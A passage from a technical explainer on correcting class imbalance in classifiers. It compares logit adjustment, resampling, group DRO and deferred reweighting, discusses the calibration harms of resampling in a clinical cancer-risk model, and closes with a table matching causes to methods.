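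Another weakness of rescaling the weight vectors is that it relies on common classes having longer vectors than rare ones. Menon and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet-32 trained by gradient descent with momentum, but not in one trained with Adam, where vector length was either unrelated to class size or greater for rarer classes. Logit adjustment uses the class frequencies directly, so it does not depend on this pattern.

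### Correcting twice, and correcting by the wrong amount

A logit-adjusted loss already removes the class priors, so a second correction removes them again. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) measured the result on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100:1, using networks also trained with a method that places objects on new backgrounds. The columns group classes by number of training images, a common division that *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* (2026) also uses.

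| Correction | All classes | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes drawn equally often | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

Using both corrections raised accuracy on the rarest classes by about 5 points over logit adjustment alone, but lowered it by nearly 14 points on the most common classes.

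Even a single correction can be too large or too small, because the prior a network has learned may differ from the class frequencies in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates this prior from the network's average outputs. Using this estimate instead of the class frequencies raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points for six methods on ImageNet-LT and by 0.4 to 1.7 points for six on iNaturalist. These small gains suggest that class frequencies are usually a good approximation of the learned prior.

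A more serious limit is that logit adjustment assumes the examples within each class are distributed the same way in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this fails for rare classes, because a few training examples do not show how varied the class is, while new examples remain widely scattered. Logit adjustment can't correct this mismatch because it only subtracts a constant from each class's logit.

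### Correcting for groups

None of these methods helps if the classes are balanced but some groups within them are rare, as with cows on sand. If the groups are labelled, a developer can resample or reweight them in the same way as classes. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used on Waterbirds, instead aims for the lowest possible loss on whichever group is doing worst. Each training step has three parts:

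1. The program computes the average loss of each group.
2. It multiplies each group's weight by e^(step size × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. It updates the network with the weighted sum of the group losses.

For example, suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.1 and 2.0. With a step size of 0.5, their weights are multiplied by e^0.05 = 1.05 and e^1 = 2.72, which gives 28% and 72% after normalization. Because the weights depend on the losses rather than on the number of examples, a common but difficult group may get much more extra weight than a rare group that the network already handles well.

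Group DRO can fail for the same reason as fixed loss weights. Once the training loss on every group is close to zero, reweighting the groups makes little difference. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with a strong penalty on large network weights or with early stopping, so that a network that relies on the background still makes training errors on the rare groups.

Another option is to keep the features and retrain only the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. This can work if the features already represent both the bird and the background, because the last layer then only has to stop using the background. But with only 56 waterbirds on land, the balanced set contains at most 4 × 56 = 224 of the original training images. A last layer with 2,048 inputs, as in ResNet-50, can usually fit any labels for that many images, so this method also needs a penalty on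 large weights. Both methods require someone to identify the spurious feature and label the groups in at least part of the data.

Researchers are still testing how much last-layer retraining can improve accuracy on rare classes. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) applies it to networks already trained with a logit-adjusted loss, to find out how much more rare-class accuracy it can get from their existing features.

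### When reweighting improves the features

Cao and colleagues found, as Kang, Xie and colleagues did, that ordinary training gave better features than reweighting or resampling. They compared the features learned before the learning rate drops by training new linear classifiers on them with a large balanced dataset.

This led Cao and colleagues to defer reweighting. Their method trains without it until the last reduction of the learning rate, then starts reweighting. On iNaturalist, deferral lowered the error from 42.9% to 36.3% with standard cross-entropy and from 35.4% to 32.0% with the LDAM loss. They note that the reason deferral works is not fully clear.

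Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?*, looked for the reason in a model simple enough to analyse. The two classes are clouds of points centred at +c and −c in a high-dimensional space, and the network learns a single direction. The direction from one centre to the other separates the classes best, so they measure the quality of the learned feature by the cosine of the angle between it and that direction.

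Ordinary training, with equal weights for all examples, gave the best feature provided that the classes were equally spread out and the boundary lay midway between their centres. The result then did not depend on the imbalance ratio or on which of a wide range of symmetrical losses was used.

This happens because the classes are symmetric. Reversing the sign of every example in the −c class makes the two clouds coincide, so all the examples are equally informative about the same direction. Weighting some more heavily then wastes information. In a simple average of 100 minority and 900 majority examples, weights that make the classes count equally leave as much random error as an unweighted average of 360 examples.

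When the classes have different spreads, reweighting can help, but the best weights don't necessarily favour the minority. With standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 and the boundary still in the middle, the best weights favoured the class with the smaller spread, whose examples are more informative. This held whether the wider class made up 50% or 20% of the data.

The position of the boundary also matters. When Obuchi and Tanaka chose the boundary that minimised cross-entropy on data with 20% minority examples, they got the best feature by giving the minority no weight, but the boundary was then far from both classes and useless. They call this counterintuitive and warn that the combined effect of loss, classifier and weights is hard to predict.

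The analysis relies on the replica method, a technique from physics that is not mathematically rigorous, but simulations with 400 dimensions closely matched its results. Real networks may not meet the equal-spread condition. Obuchi and Tanaka support it by pointing to neural collapse, in which the training features of each class shrink to a single point, but the features of new minority examples can remain widely spread even when the training features collapse. The model also learns only one direction from fixed inputs, so it does not cover the early stage in which a deep network may fail to develop features for the minority class.

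### Whether to correct at all

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that imbalance is not a problem in itself and that correcting it can do harm. Their main example uses data on 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of which were malignant. They predicted malignancy from age, tumour size and the number of small growths inside the tumour, using logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with one sigmoid output and no hidden layer.

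Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE left the ROC AUC at 0.79 to 0.80, the same as without correction. But all three made the models greatly overestimate the risk of cancer. Correcting the average predicted risk would require lowering the log-odds by 1.3 to 1.5, whereas the uncorrected models needed almost no change.

This is close to the amount the theory of class priors predicts. The training set contained 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours, and ln(518/2,177) is −1.44. Balancing the classes removed this constant and so raised the log-odds by 1.44, which means a woman with a true risk of 20% would get an estimate of about 51%.

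At a threshold of 50%, correcting the imbalance raised recall, the share of cancers found, from about 30% to between 69% and 75%, but lowered the share of benign tumours classified correctly from 96% to between 74% and 78%. Lowering the threshold of the uncorrected model to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave results in the same ranges without distorting the probabilities.

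The distortion matters if doctors act on the probabilities. A doctor who refers patients above a 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary referrals for each necessary one. If the model overstates the risk, there will be more unnecessary referrals than that. At thresholds of 30% or more, using the corrected models to decide referrals did more harm than referring nobody, by a measure that weighs necessary against unnecessary referrals. In simulations with 1% positives, correction did not systematically raise ROC AUC, and undersampling often lowered it.

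*Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites similar evidence from other kinds of model. Carriero and colleagues simulated several machine-learning algorithms and found that uncorrected models were always calibrated at least as well as resampled ones. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* describes more mixed results. Welvaars and colleagues found that resampling could improve the apparent ranking of patients for some algorithms but often worsened calibration, and a recent review found that the effects vary with the context.

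The argument against correction is strongest when the model has learned the rare class as well as the data allow. Logistic regression with three predictors and 518 positives probably has, because it has no hidden features to learn and its loss has a single minimum that standard software can find. A deep network may still have a recall of zero after dozens of epochs, and moving the threshold will not help if its outputs do not distinguish the classes. Francazi and colleagues achieved faster learning with balanced batches, which they could not have done by moving the threshold.

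Cao and colleagues removed 90% of the negative reviews from a set of film reviews and trained a network to classify the rest. On balanced validation data, the error on negative reviews was 70.8% with ordinary training, 42.1% with reweighting and 30.8% with LDAM and deferred reweighting. The error on positive reviews rose from 2.9% to about 5%. The study did not test moving the threshold of the ordinarily trained network, which might have produced part of the same gain.

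Menon and colleagues compared adjusting a deep network's logits after training with adjusting them in the training loss. Adjusting them after training moves the thresholds without changing what the network has learned. With τ = 1, it achieved 94% of the improvement from the logit-adjusted loss on CIFAR-10, 61% on CIFAR-100, 82% on ImageNet-LT and 93% on iNaturalist. Most of the benefit therefore came from moving the thresholds, as Van den Goorbergh and colleagues would expect, but on CIFAR-100 more than a third depended on changing the training.

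It is less clear whether correction harms the calibration of deep networks as much. The derivation for loss weights applies to any model that reaches the lowest possible loss, so a deep network trained with inverse-frequency weights should also overstate the probability of a rare class. But deep networks are often badly calibrated even without correction, and if the effect of the weights fades during training, the distortion they cause should fade too. Menon and colleagues measured errors, not calibration, and the clinical evidence comes mainly from models with a modest number of predictors. The safest course is to measure calibration on data with realistic class frequencies after any correction.

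### A comparison with a pretrained network

*Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) compares several corrections on a pretrained ResNet fine-tuned on long-tailed versions of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet. Focal loss, one of the methods in the table, gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. The last row shows the paper's own method, CAR.

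| Method | Accuracy at 50:1 | At 100:1 | At 200:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 54.9% | 50.4% | 47.9% |
| Focal loss | 61.1% | 54.8% | 50.9% |
| Weights by effective number | 61.5% | 53.0% | 49.4% |
| LDAM with deferred reweighting | 57.8% | 52.2% | 49.4% |
| CAR | 64.5% | 59.5% | 54.2% |

Every correction improved on ordinary training, even though the networks were pretrained. But the benefit of the three older methods shrank as the imbalance grew, from 3–7 points at 50:1 to 1.5–3 points at 200:1. A growing shortage of examples in the rarest classes could explain this, since none of the three methods adds any.

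The methods also rank differently than in earlier results. When Cao and colleagues trained networks from scratch on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at 100:1, focal loss and ordinary training both had an error of 29.6%, while LDAM with deferred reweighting had an error of 23.0%. On the pretrained network, focal loss beat LDAM at all three ratios. The two comparisons used different datasets, networks and tuning, so they do not show that pretraining caused the reversal. The 2026 figures also come from researchers presenting a competing method, and overall accuracy does not show how well each method performed on the rarest classes.

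### Matching the method to the cause

Before choosing a correction, a developer can narrow down the cause with a few measurements, starting with how well the network ranks examples, for instance by ROC AUC. If it ranks them well, the training may need no change.

| Cause | Typical sign | Suitable method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies or the costs of errors differ from those assumed | Good ranking and calibration, but low recall at the current threshold | Move the threshold or adjust the logits after training | More false alarms |
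| The rare class is learned late | Its training recall is still rising when training stops | Longer training, balanced batches or per-class gradient normalisation | More computation, or distorted probabilities |
| The last layer favours common classes | Retraining that layer greatly improves rare classes | Retrain the last layer or use a logit-adjusted loss | Lower accuracy on common classes |
| Too few rare examples | High training recall but poor ranking of new examples | More varied data, pretraining or larger margins | Collecting data, or tuning the margins |
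| A spurious feature | Low accuracy on one group although the classes are balanced | Group DRO or a last layer trained on balanced groups | Labelling the groups |
| A combination that never occurs | Failure only in situations absent from training | New examples of that combination | Collecting or simulating them |

The signs can overlap, and one network may have several of these problems. A rare class in a long-tailed dataset often has both too few examples and a last layer biased against it. In that case, adjusting the logits will recover only part of the lost accuracy.
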